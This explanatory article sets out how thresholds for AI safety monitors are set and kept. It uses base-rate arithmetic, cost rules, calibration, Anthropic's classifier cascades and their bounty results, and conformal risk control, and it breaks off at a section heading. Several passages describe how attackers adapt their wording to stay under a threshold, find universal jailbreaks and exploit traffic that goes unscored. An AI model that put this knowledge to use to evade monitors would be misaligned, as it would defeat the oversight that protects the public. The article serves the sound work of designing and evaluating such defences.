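# Setting and Maintaining Thresholds for Reference-Free Safety Monitors

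## What it means to judge one output against a fixed bar

A reference-free safety monitor is software that scores a single item, such as a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or a social media post, and triggers an action when the score crosses a fixed number, called the threshold. The monitor has no correct answer or second item to compare it with. AI companies use such monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, and hospitals use similar systems to warn when patients are in danger. Somebody has to choose the threshold, usually with the help of a limited number of hand-labelled examples, and it then stays in force while the traffic, the monitored system and the people trying to get past the monitor all change.

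Much of the appeal is speed, which matters when a monitor checks a million outputs a day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists "is this response safe to display?" among the narrow questions that a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model that writes out its reasoning typically takes half a second to five seconds.

### A score and a threshold

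*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reduces the monitor to two parts. An external model produces a score at each step of a language model's output, and a rule raises an alarm the first time that score falls below a threshold. The score is the probability that the output is safe, so a low value signals danger. Monitors more usually use a score that rises as harm becomes more likely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention for probes built at Google DeepMind, which are small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activations. If a probe's score for a prompt exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue.

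A flag is a score crossing the threshold, whatever happens next. It may stop the reply, send the item to a human reviewer, or trigger a slower, better monitor. Kramár and colleagues also test a cascade, which needs two thresholds. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between.

Judging an output against a fixed bar is different from checking it against a correct answer, and one of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments did both. Two language models worked through mathematics problems with known solutions. A third model compared each final answer with the solution, and on that test one of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 26%. This comparison needs no threshold, since an answer either matches or does not. The monitor worked without the solutions, using a verifier model's running estimate of whether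 each step was sound. The researchers used the solutions only to set the threshold beforehand and to grade the alarms afterwards. Harmful content has no such solutions, because a harmless reply does not have to match any particular text, so a person has to read each item and judge it.

The alternative to a fixed bar is to compare outputs with each other. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates pointwise models, which score each response on its own, from pairwise models, which take two responses and return the better one. A comparison always produces a winner, even when both responses are bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) measured this effect in a common procedure that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses rose from 1 to 32, the number of cases in which the procedure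 kept an unacceptable one more than doubled.

### Why comparison scores have no zero

The distinction matters partly because people use comparison scores as absolute ones. Many scoring models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write a good one or grade it on a scale. Developers use these models, called reward models, mainly to train chatbots. Because a reward model gives a single number for a single reply, it is tempting to set a bar on that number.

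Most of them rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to the ranking of players by the results of their matches. Each reply a has a strength r(a), with higher meaning better, and

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states formally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A developer therefore cannot determine which of the two is right from same-prompt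 comparisons, however many they collect.

Suppose two replies to one prompt score 3 and 2, two replies to another score 1 and 0, and the operator lets through anything above 1.5. Both replies to the first prompt pass and both replies to the second fail. Adding 2 to every score on the second prompt would make all four replies pass, but it would not change the ranking within each prompt, the 73% predicted chance that the better reply wins, or how well the model fits its training data. Some developers remove this ambiguity by shifting the scores to average zero on every prompt. This does not suit safety work, because a prompt whose replies are all dangerous then has the same average as one whose replies are all harmless.

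In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept the top 30% of replies in one half of a dataset of rated chatbot answers. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35% of the other half, which is tolerable, but 46 to 60% of a second dataset. Some of that rise may reflect real differences in quality, since the replies in the two datasets come from different sources. Even so, an operator who had planned to keep 30% of replies would have kept far more.

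The same experiments suggest that a reward model's absolute level is not pure noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other replies to the same prompt, which left every within-prompt ranking intact. This changed between 23 and 50% of the selected replies and made the selections worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The two largest losses came from models trained only on pairwise preferences. So the level can carry useful information even where the training objective does not require it, but nothing guarantees that it will, and the experiments measured helpfulness, not harm.

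Rho and Lee supply the missing zero by letting annotators reject all the candidate replies instead of choosing one. A reply's score is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks it over rejection, so a positive score means acceptable and a negative one unacceptable. In their tests, a guardrail on this score cut the number of bad replies that got through by 70%. The zero still has to be checked, because it varies with the prompt and shifts if a developer rebalances the training data to change the share of rejections. The variation by prompt is deliberate, and makes the standard stricter for a factual question than for a story request. An earlier preference dataset already had a label for "neither response is valid", but its makers discarded those examples as unsuitable for training.

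### The error rates, and a running example

Even a score with a sound zero separates harmful from harmless items imperfectly, and several rates help describe its errors. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, before any monitor acts. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that do not cross the threshold, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that do cross it. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals, which differ enormously when harm is rare.

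Suppose a chatbot produces one million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor misses 5% of the harmful outputs and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Both error rates look excellent, and yet precision is 95 in 1,095, or just under 9%. Ten out of eleven flags fall on harmless outputs. In general, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets it out, with p for the base rate:

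precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99% of these outputs.

A base rate of one in ten thousand is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. The company says it has to tolerate false positives to get useful recall, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

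The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces the calculation, which assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions of ten records each, for a base rate of two in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

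The same is true in the running example. Catching all 100 harmful outputs instead of 95 would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to 49%.

### Moving the threshold

With a given score, an operator can adjust only the threshold, so lowering the false positive rate raises the false negative rate. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. The figures below extend the example with invented but plausible rates for two other settings.

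| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful outputs missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2% | 1% | 2 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Original | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Higher | 20% | 0.01% | 20 | about 100 | about 44% |

The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) recommends it over single-number summaries because it keeps all the information about a classifier's performance. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, and improving the curve itself requires a better score. When Schirmer and colleagues held false alarms near 30% in their mathematics experiment, monitors that used a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used the generating model's own word-by-word confidence caught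 about half. Changing the threshold on the weaker score could not have closed that gap without raising more false alarms.

The ROC curve leaves out the base rate. It plots the share of harmful outputs flagged against the share of harmless outputs flagged, so it looks the same whether one output in ten is harmful or one in ten thousand. A vendor can therefore publish an impressive curve for a monitor that has only 9% precision when the buyer uses it.

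### What an error costs

Picking a point on the curve requires some view of how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard treatment. Let q be the probability that a particular output is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless output and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the output is harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

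(1 − q) × C_FP ≤ q × C_miss, that is, when q ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss).

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through an example in which a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, which raises the bar to 0.8. For safety monitors, a miss is usually much worse than a false flag. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the bar is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the right policy is to flag some outputs that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

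Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is badly set. The rule concerns an item exactly at the threshold, which should be harmless about 999 times in 1,000 when the ratio is 1,000 to 1. The 9% precision in the running example is an average over everything above the threshold. If a false flag counts as one unit of loss, the total loss is about 6,000 units a day at the original threshold, 12,000 at the lower one and 20,100 at the higher one.

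The ratio of 1,000 has no obvious source, because there is no market price for a harmful answer that reaches a user. The two kinds of error also often harm different people: a false alarm may block a student's chemistry question, while a miss may help somebody hurt a stranger. The harm varies from item to item as well. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, so no single figure fits every transaction, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) allows for this with a separate threshold for each record. A monitor with one threshold for all topics treats a missed insult as being as serious as a missed weapons recipe.

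People who disagree about the ratio can sometimes still agree on the threshold. Of the three settings in the table, the original has the lowest total loss for any ratio between about 60 and about 3,000, so a manager who says 100 and a colleague who says 2,000 would both choose it. Someone who puts the ratio at 10,000 would choose the lower setting, and measuring the monitor further will not settle that disagreement.

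Developers may also set the ratio implicitly. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, with most of the weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. Weights on rates are easy to misread as weights on individual errors. In the running example, one percentage point of miss rate is one output, while one percentage point of false positive rate is about 10,000 outputs. Equal weights on the two rates would therefore treat one miss as being as bad as roughly 10,000 false flags.

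### Calibration

The cost rule takes a probability as its input, but a monitor's score may not be one. A score is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of harm at every value, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the best policy for an operator who has only a calibrated score is to treat it as the true probability and apply the same bar.

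A calibrated monitor can still be useless. In the running example, one output in ten thousand is harmful, so a monitor that gave every output a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. A monitor can also rank outputs well without being calibrated. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that tends to put items in the right order but gives probabilities much too close to 0 or 1.

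The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the items into bins by score, takes in each bin the gap between the average score and the actual share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − harmful share in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and N the number overall. If 900 items score 0.1 and 90 of them are harmful, that bin has no gap. If another 100 score 0.8 and only 60 are harmful, the gap is 0.2, and the total error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Lower is better.

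Expected calibration error can mislead badly when harms are rare. A monitor that scored every output in the running example at zero would have an error of 0.0001, close to perfect. With ten equal bins, a bar at 0.001 falls in the lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 0.1, and averaging over that bin hides any error near the bar. Published calibration figures may also concern a different task. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, reports calibration on picking the better of two responses. A good result there means that the model's confidence in its choices matches how often they are right. It does not show whether the score of a single response matches any frequency of harm.

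When scores are not calibrated, the formula gives a bar with no particular meaning. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that a threshold computed from costs does not secure the intended error rates when the model is overconfident. Asking a chatbot to state a probability of harm does not solve the problem, since Roitman describes such stated confidence as notoriously poorly calibrated. For scores that rank items well, Elkan instead recommends finding the threshold empirically, by trying many values on a set of labelled items (the calibration set) and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

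Setting a threshold from a labelled calibration set works, but it takes many labels. Suppose the operator wants to confirm that outputs scoring near 0.001 are harmful one time in a thousand. If they are, ten thousand labelled outputs at that score would contain about ten harmful ones, barely enough to tell a rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand. The threshold is also fitted to the traffic, definitions and attackers from the weeks when the calibration set was collected.

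### What can change under a fixed threshold

The inputs may change while everything else stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and one design, which takes a weighted average over the whole text, flagged too many harmless long prompts. This can happen even if the share of harmful requests is constant. The same kind of request gets a different score when its form changes, so either error rate can rise or fall.

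A change in the base rate affects precision but neither error rate. If a news event made harmful outputs five times as common in the running example, 500 a day instead of 100, precision would rise from 9% to 32% and the monitor would appear to have improved. Scores calibrated before the change would all be too low, though Elkan gives a correction for when only the base rate has changed.

The definition of "harmful" may also change. OpenAI warns that its estimates of rare conversations could change materially as it refines its taxonomies, the written guides to what counts as a sign of distress and as a good reply. A revised guide can turn a correct pass into a miss even when the message and its score stay the same. The boundary was already unclear, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

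An adversary also changes the inputs, but in response to the monitor. People who want a harmful answer can search for wordings that score below the threshold and keep the ones that work. A miss rate measured on last month's attacks then understates this month's. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt this way.

An operator who knew the true label of every item would notice any of these changes quickly, but reviewers usually see only the outputs the monitor has flagged. In the running example, they can calculate precision from the 1,095 flagged outputs, but they won't see the five misses among the nearly 999,000 unflagged outputs unless someone samples those too.

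## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a threshold set by a refusal budget

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, uses monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to try to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An operator who cannot see what a monitor misses can still count what it flags, and Anthropic bases its thresholds on that count. It sets a refusal budget, which is the share of ordinary conversations the monitors may refuse, and chooses the threshold to match. It then pays outsiders to attack the system and find out what gets through.

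A refusal budget needs no labels, because the flag rate combines correct flags and false ones. With p for the base rate,

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

If the monitor flags harmful items at least as often as harmless ones, the false positive rate cannot exceed the flag rate. An operator who keeps flags to 0.1% of a set of conversations therefore knows, without anyone reading them, that the monitor flags at most 0.1% of the harmless ones. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.1095% and the false positive rate is 0.1%.

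The score doesn't have to be calibrated either, since only the order of the scores matters. The operator scores a set of ordinary conversations, sorts them by score, and puts the threshold just low enough to flag the top 0.1%. The set has to be large, because with 10,000 conversations the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and by chance the monitor could flag anything from about 0.05% to 0.18% of similar traffic.

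### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic has since replaced. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and which is forbidden, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for every category. The developers then add variants by translating these examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They train the classifiers on the resulting set and a pool of harmless material.

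The list's rules on permitted content matter as much as its rules on forbidden content. Adding training examples written from the permitted rules improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. Without these examples, the classifier doesn't learn where permitted chemistry ends and gives high scores to harmless questions. The threshold then has to rise to keep refusals within the budget, so the classifier misses more attacks.

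Detailed rules also determine what counts as an error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a separate project covering other kinds of harm, had six language models label the same conversations. With paragraph-length definitions, disagreement ranged from 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With a detailed constitution, it fell below 3 per 1,000 for the strongest models. These figures overstate disagreement in ordinary traffic because the sample included extra conversations suspected of being harmful, but they are large compared with a budget of one refusal per 1,000.

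The first version used two classifiers, one that read the user's prompt and one that scored the reply as the model wrote it. At every token (a word or piece of a word), this second, streaming classifier estimated from the text so far how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the software stopped the reply. It could not take back what the user had already seen, or resume if later text would have looked innocent. Whether a reply was stopped therefore depended on its highest score at any token, and a longer reply had more chances to cross the threshold.

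A classifier can miss by stopping a reply only after harmful information has appeared, and a score for the whole reply would not reveal this. Sharma and colleagues cut blocked replies off where the classifier would have intervened and found that harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of attack attempts.

### The first system's 0.38 points

Anthropic began with a prototype that strongly favored security over convenience and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer forbidden questions across a whole subject, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions. This is weak evidence about the security of the more permissive threshold that customers would get, since few of them would accept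 a chatbot that refuses almost half of their requests.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in their own collection while staying within explicit limits on false alarms. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The limit was 5% on single-turn questions and on a set of harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

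That rise is 19 of the 5,000 conversations. If the classifiers only added 19 refusals to those the model made anyway, the standard error is √(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000), or about 0.09 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 0.21 to 0.55 points. For a service with a million conversations a day, that is about 2,100 to 5,500 extra refusals daily.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the system, calls the rise not statistically significant. That fits a calculation that treats the refusal rates of the guarded and unguarded models as if they came from two separate samples. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.22 percentage points, and the confidence interval would run from just below zero to about 0.8 points. But a classifier on top of a model can add refusals and can hardly remove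 any, so the lack of significance is no reason to think that the classifiers added none.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after attackers beat its two classifiers by making the prompt and the reply each look harmless on its own. The replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the reply together with its prompt. The researchers compared four systems: a new implementation of the old pair, a single exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade, and a final system that adds a probe. They calibrated the first two systems, and the cascade's second stage as if it worked alone, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

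Anthropic tested the final system in shadow deployment, where a monitor scores live traffic without acting on the scores. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shadow deployment measures the flag rate on real traffic before any user gets a refusal. It also supplies far more data than a small sample, since 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three flags at that rate. However, it cannot measure how people respond to refusals. An innocent user may rephrase the question and trigger the monitor again, and an attacker may start searching for the monitor's limits.

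Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The measurement covered all queries, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Most of the drop also did not require the new architecture, because the new implementation of the old pair refused only 0.073% of live traffic once the researchers had tuned it to the 0.1% budget. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Since the operator roughly sets the refusal rate, it is more useful to compare how many attacks each system stops at a similar rate and what it costs to run.

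### Why a cascade needs two thresholds

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The cascade, like the one that Kramár and colleagues tested, reduces this by sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing, but the user still gets an answer unless the second stage also raises a false alarm. An attack that the first stage misses gets through, because the second stage never checks it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test collections, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold according to the refusal budget.

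The cascade's recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on what it receives. Suppose, in the running example, that the first stage escalates 100,000 of the million daily outputs, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones, and the second stage catches 95% of those 98. The cascade then stops about 93 harmful outputs. If the first stage used a threshold strict enough for refusals, its weaker model might escalate only 70 harmful outputs, and even a perfect second stage could not stop the other 30. Filtering at the loose threshold also makes the second stage's work easier, because about one in 1,000 of the outputs it reads is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all outputs.

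The first-stage model needs about a third as much compute as the second-stage model to process the same traffic. The first stage processes all the traffic and the second stage a tenth of it, so the first stage accounts for (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10), or 77%, of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. This is why they replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the guarded model has already done and adds almost no compute.

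In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both on a log-odds scale. The main reason for combining them is that their mistakes are less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. The system needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that the old pair needed. The researchers also smoothed the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not end a reply.

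### What the paid attacks can rank

To measure misses, Anthropic ran a bounty programme that invited people to attack each system and get it to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. The last column of the table gives the 95% range of true rates that fits each count, assuming discoveries are independent random events (a Poisson distribution).

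| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four ranges overlap. If the old pair and the final system were equally secure, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two campaigns would split at least this favourably for the final system about 15% of the time. One more vulnerability would have doubled the final system's rate and put it above the rates of the other two new designs. Together, the three new systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with the old pair's 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. This is modest evidence for judging prompts and replies together, but the counts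 do not support any ranking among the new systems.

The true uncertainty is larger because the campaigns differed. The systems guarded different Claude models. Before testing the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. The larger prize and the sample questions probably helped the attackers, which would make the new systems look worse than they are. The query counts include only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter removes people who were using the free access for something else, but it makes the denominator depend on the monitor under test.

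No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got all eight answers from the cascade at close to full detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful attack may get less accurate answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of difficult science questions under two kinds of disguise that attackers used, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

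### One miss rate, many attempts

Ordinary users ask a question once or twice, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has probability p of getting past the monitor and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Miss probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
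|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5 in a million | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The running example's 5% miss rate lets five harmful outputs a day through if 100 people each try once, but it hardly slows down one person who tries 100 times. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 10%, the monitor could miss at most about one attempt in 9,500.

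Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests because one in twenty kinds of request always gets through and the others never do. An attacker who keeps rewording a request of a single kind then has the same 5% chance of success after 100 attempts as after one. Sharma and colleagues found large differences between questions in the prototype's bounty programme, where only four submitted attacks succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

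Attackers also learn, and a method that works once may work on the next question or for anyone they share it with. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week, and 339 people tried to break it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If success had been equally likely throughout the week, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it says it would not do in practice.

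Assuming independence can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that each step has a 95% chance of success with fully detailed answers and 50% with half the detail, and that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, the classifiers lower the chance of success per step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps from about 8% to about two in a million. The researchers present this as an illustration and point out that people can recover from a bad answer by asking again.

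Because attackers adapt, red-teaming has to continue after launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a standing bounty of up to $45,000 with more than 100 active participants a month, and a dedicated bounty before each significant change to the classifiers. The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but it did learn of private ones, which took longer to fix than it had hoped. Government testers in the United States and Britain found another that, according to Anthropic, led it to rework the design instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

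The same *Risk Report* says that Anthropic has put less effort into offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers review past traffic, because it had not found the results actionable enough. Offline monitoring could have estimated how often real users get past the classifiers, which a bounty programme cannot do.

### What the budget does not control

A refusal budget limits how often users are refused, but it doesn't limit the miss rate. A monitor that flagged one conversation in 1,000 at random would meet a 0.1% budget and miss 99.9% of harmful conversations. The method also doesn't determine what the budget should be. Anthropic accepted a refusal rate of 44% for the prototype and 0.1% for the later systems, and for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, it chose to block a wider range of probably harmless requests.

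A common budget makes comparisons fairer because it holds every classifier to about the same false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers, each calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier that uses far more compute. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which the WildChat budget did not capture.

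Averages over all traffic hide that sort of concentration. In the first system, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations, about nine times the overall figure. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a much harder one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones had not learned enough chemistry. An operator who cares about chemists could set a second budget for chemistry alone, but this would raise the threshold and cause more misses in the subject the monitor is there to watch.

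The budget also holds only for traffic like the calibration set. Thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat produced live rates of 0.073% for the old pair, 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. Users saw fewer refusals than the budget allowed, but a lower threshold could have used the remainder, up to two-thirds of the budget, to catch more attacks. According to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, WildChat contains little harmful content and mostly clear-cut cases, so it offers few examples near the boundary. Live traffic can differ in length as well as subject. The Claude.ai inputs that Sharma and colleagues sampled averaged about 19,000 tokens, and classifiers can behave differently on long prompts, as Google's probes did.

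Calibrating on live traffic would solve the mismatch, but it would let attackers affect the threshold. If harmful outputs in the running example rose from 100 to 500 a day, flags would rise from 1,095 to about 1,475 per million. To hold the flag rate constant, the operator would have to raise the threshold, which would let more harmful outputs through during an attack. A fixed collection such as WildChat avoids this because attackers cannot change it.

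A threshold has no effect on traffic that the monitor never scores. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. Traffic has also gone unscored by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on exchanges with about 50,000 contractors. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so no count showed that flags were missing. Anthropic later had a model read the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

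## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee: risk control on guard-model scores

A refusal budget controls the flag rate on the conversations that Anthropic used to set the threshold, but the rate on new conversations can be higher by chance. Risk control is a family of statistical methods that accounts for this variation. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 1% false alarms, and uses labelled examples to find a threshold that should meet it on future traffic. The threshold has to be more conservative when there are fewer examples. As with a refusal budget, the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

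Schirmer and colleagues tested risk control on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations, some of them scored by Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

### False alarms over a whole conversation

Their score runs the opposite way from Anthropic's. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step t where the score s_t falls below the threshold λ, so raising the threshold causes more alarms. One low score is enough, so only the lowest score in a conversation matters. The false alarm risk is

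R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at some step t, given that the conversation is safe).

This is a share of conversations, not of steps. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would wrongly stop about 18% of safe 20-step conversations if the errors were independent. Calibrating on each conversation's lowest score avoids this problem without assuming anything about how the steps depend on one another.

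### Conformal risk control

The simpler of the two calibration rules is called conformal risk control. The operator collects n conversations that reviewers have labelled safe and records the lowest score in each. For any candidate λ, the empirical risk R̂(λ) is the share of these conversations whose lowest score is below λ. The operator then picks the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

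where ε is the tolerated false alarm rate. If k of the n conversations cause false alarms, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). The rule in effect adds one imaginary conversation and counts it as a false alarm.

With 1,000 safe conversations and ε = 1%, k + 1 can be at most 10.01, so the rule allows nine false alarms. The operator sorts the conversations by their lowest scores and sets the threshold at the tenth score from the bottom. A new safe conversation then causes a false alarm only if its lowest score ranks among the bottom ten of all 1,001. If every rank is equally likely, the chance is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

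At ε = 0.1%, a threshold can produce no false alarms on the same 1,000 conversations. With fewer than 999 conversations, the term 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 0.1%, so no threshold qualifies.

This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. In the 1% example, the actual false alarm rate of the chosen threshold would fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibration sets, and would exceed 1% in about 46%. On a million safe conversations a day, a rate of 1.7% means 17,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

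### The upper-confidence-bound rule

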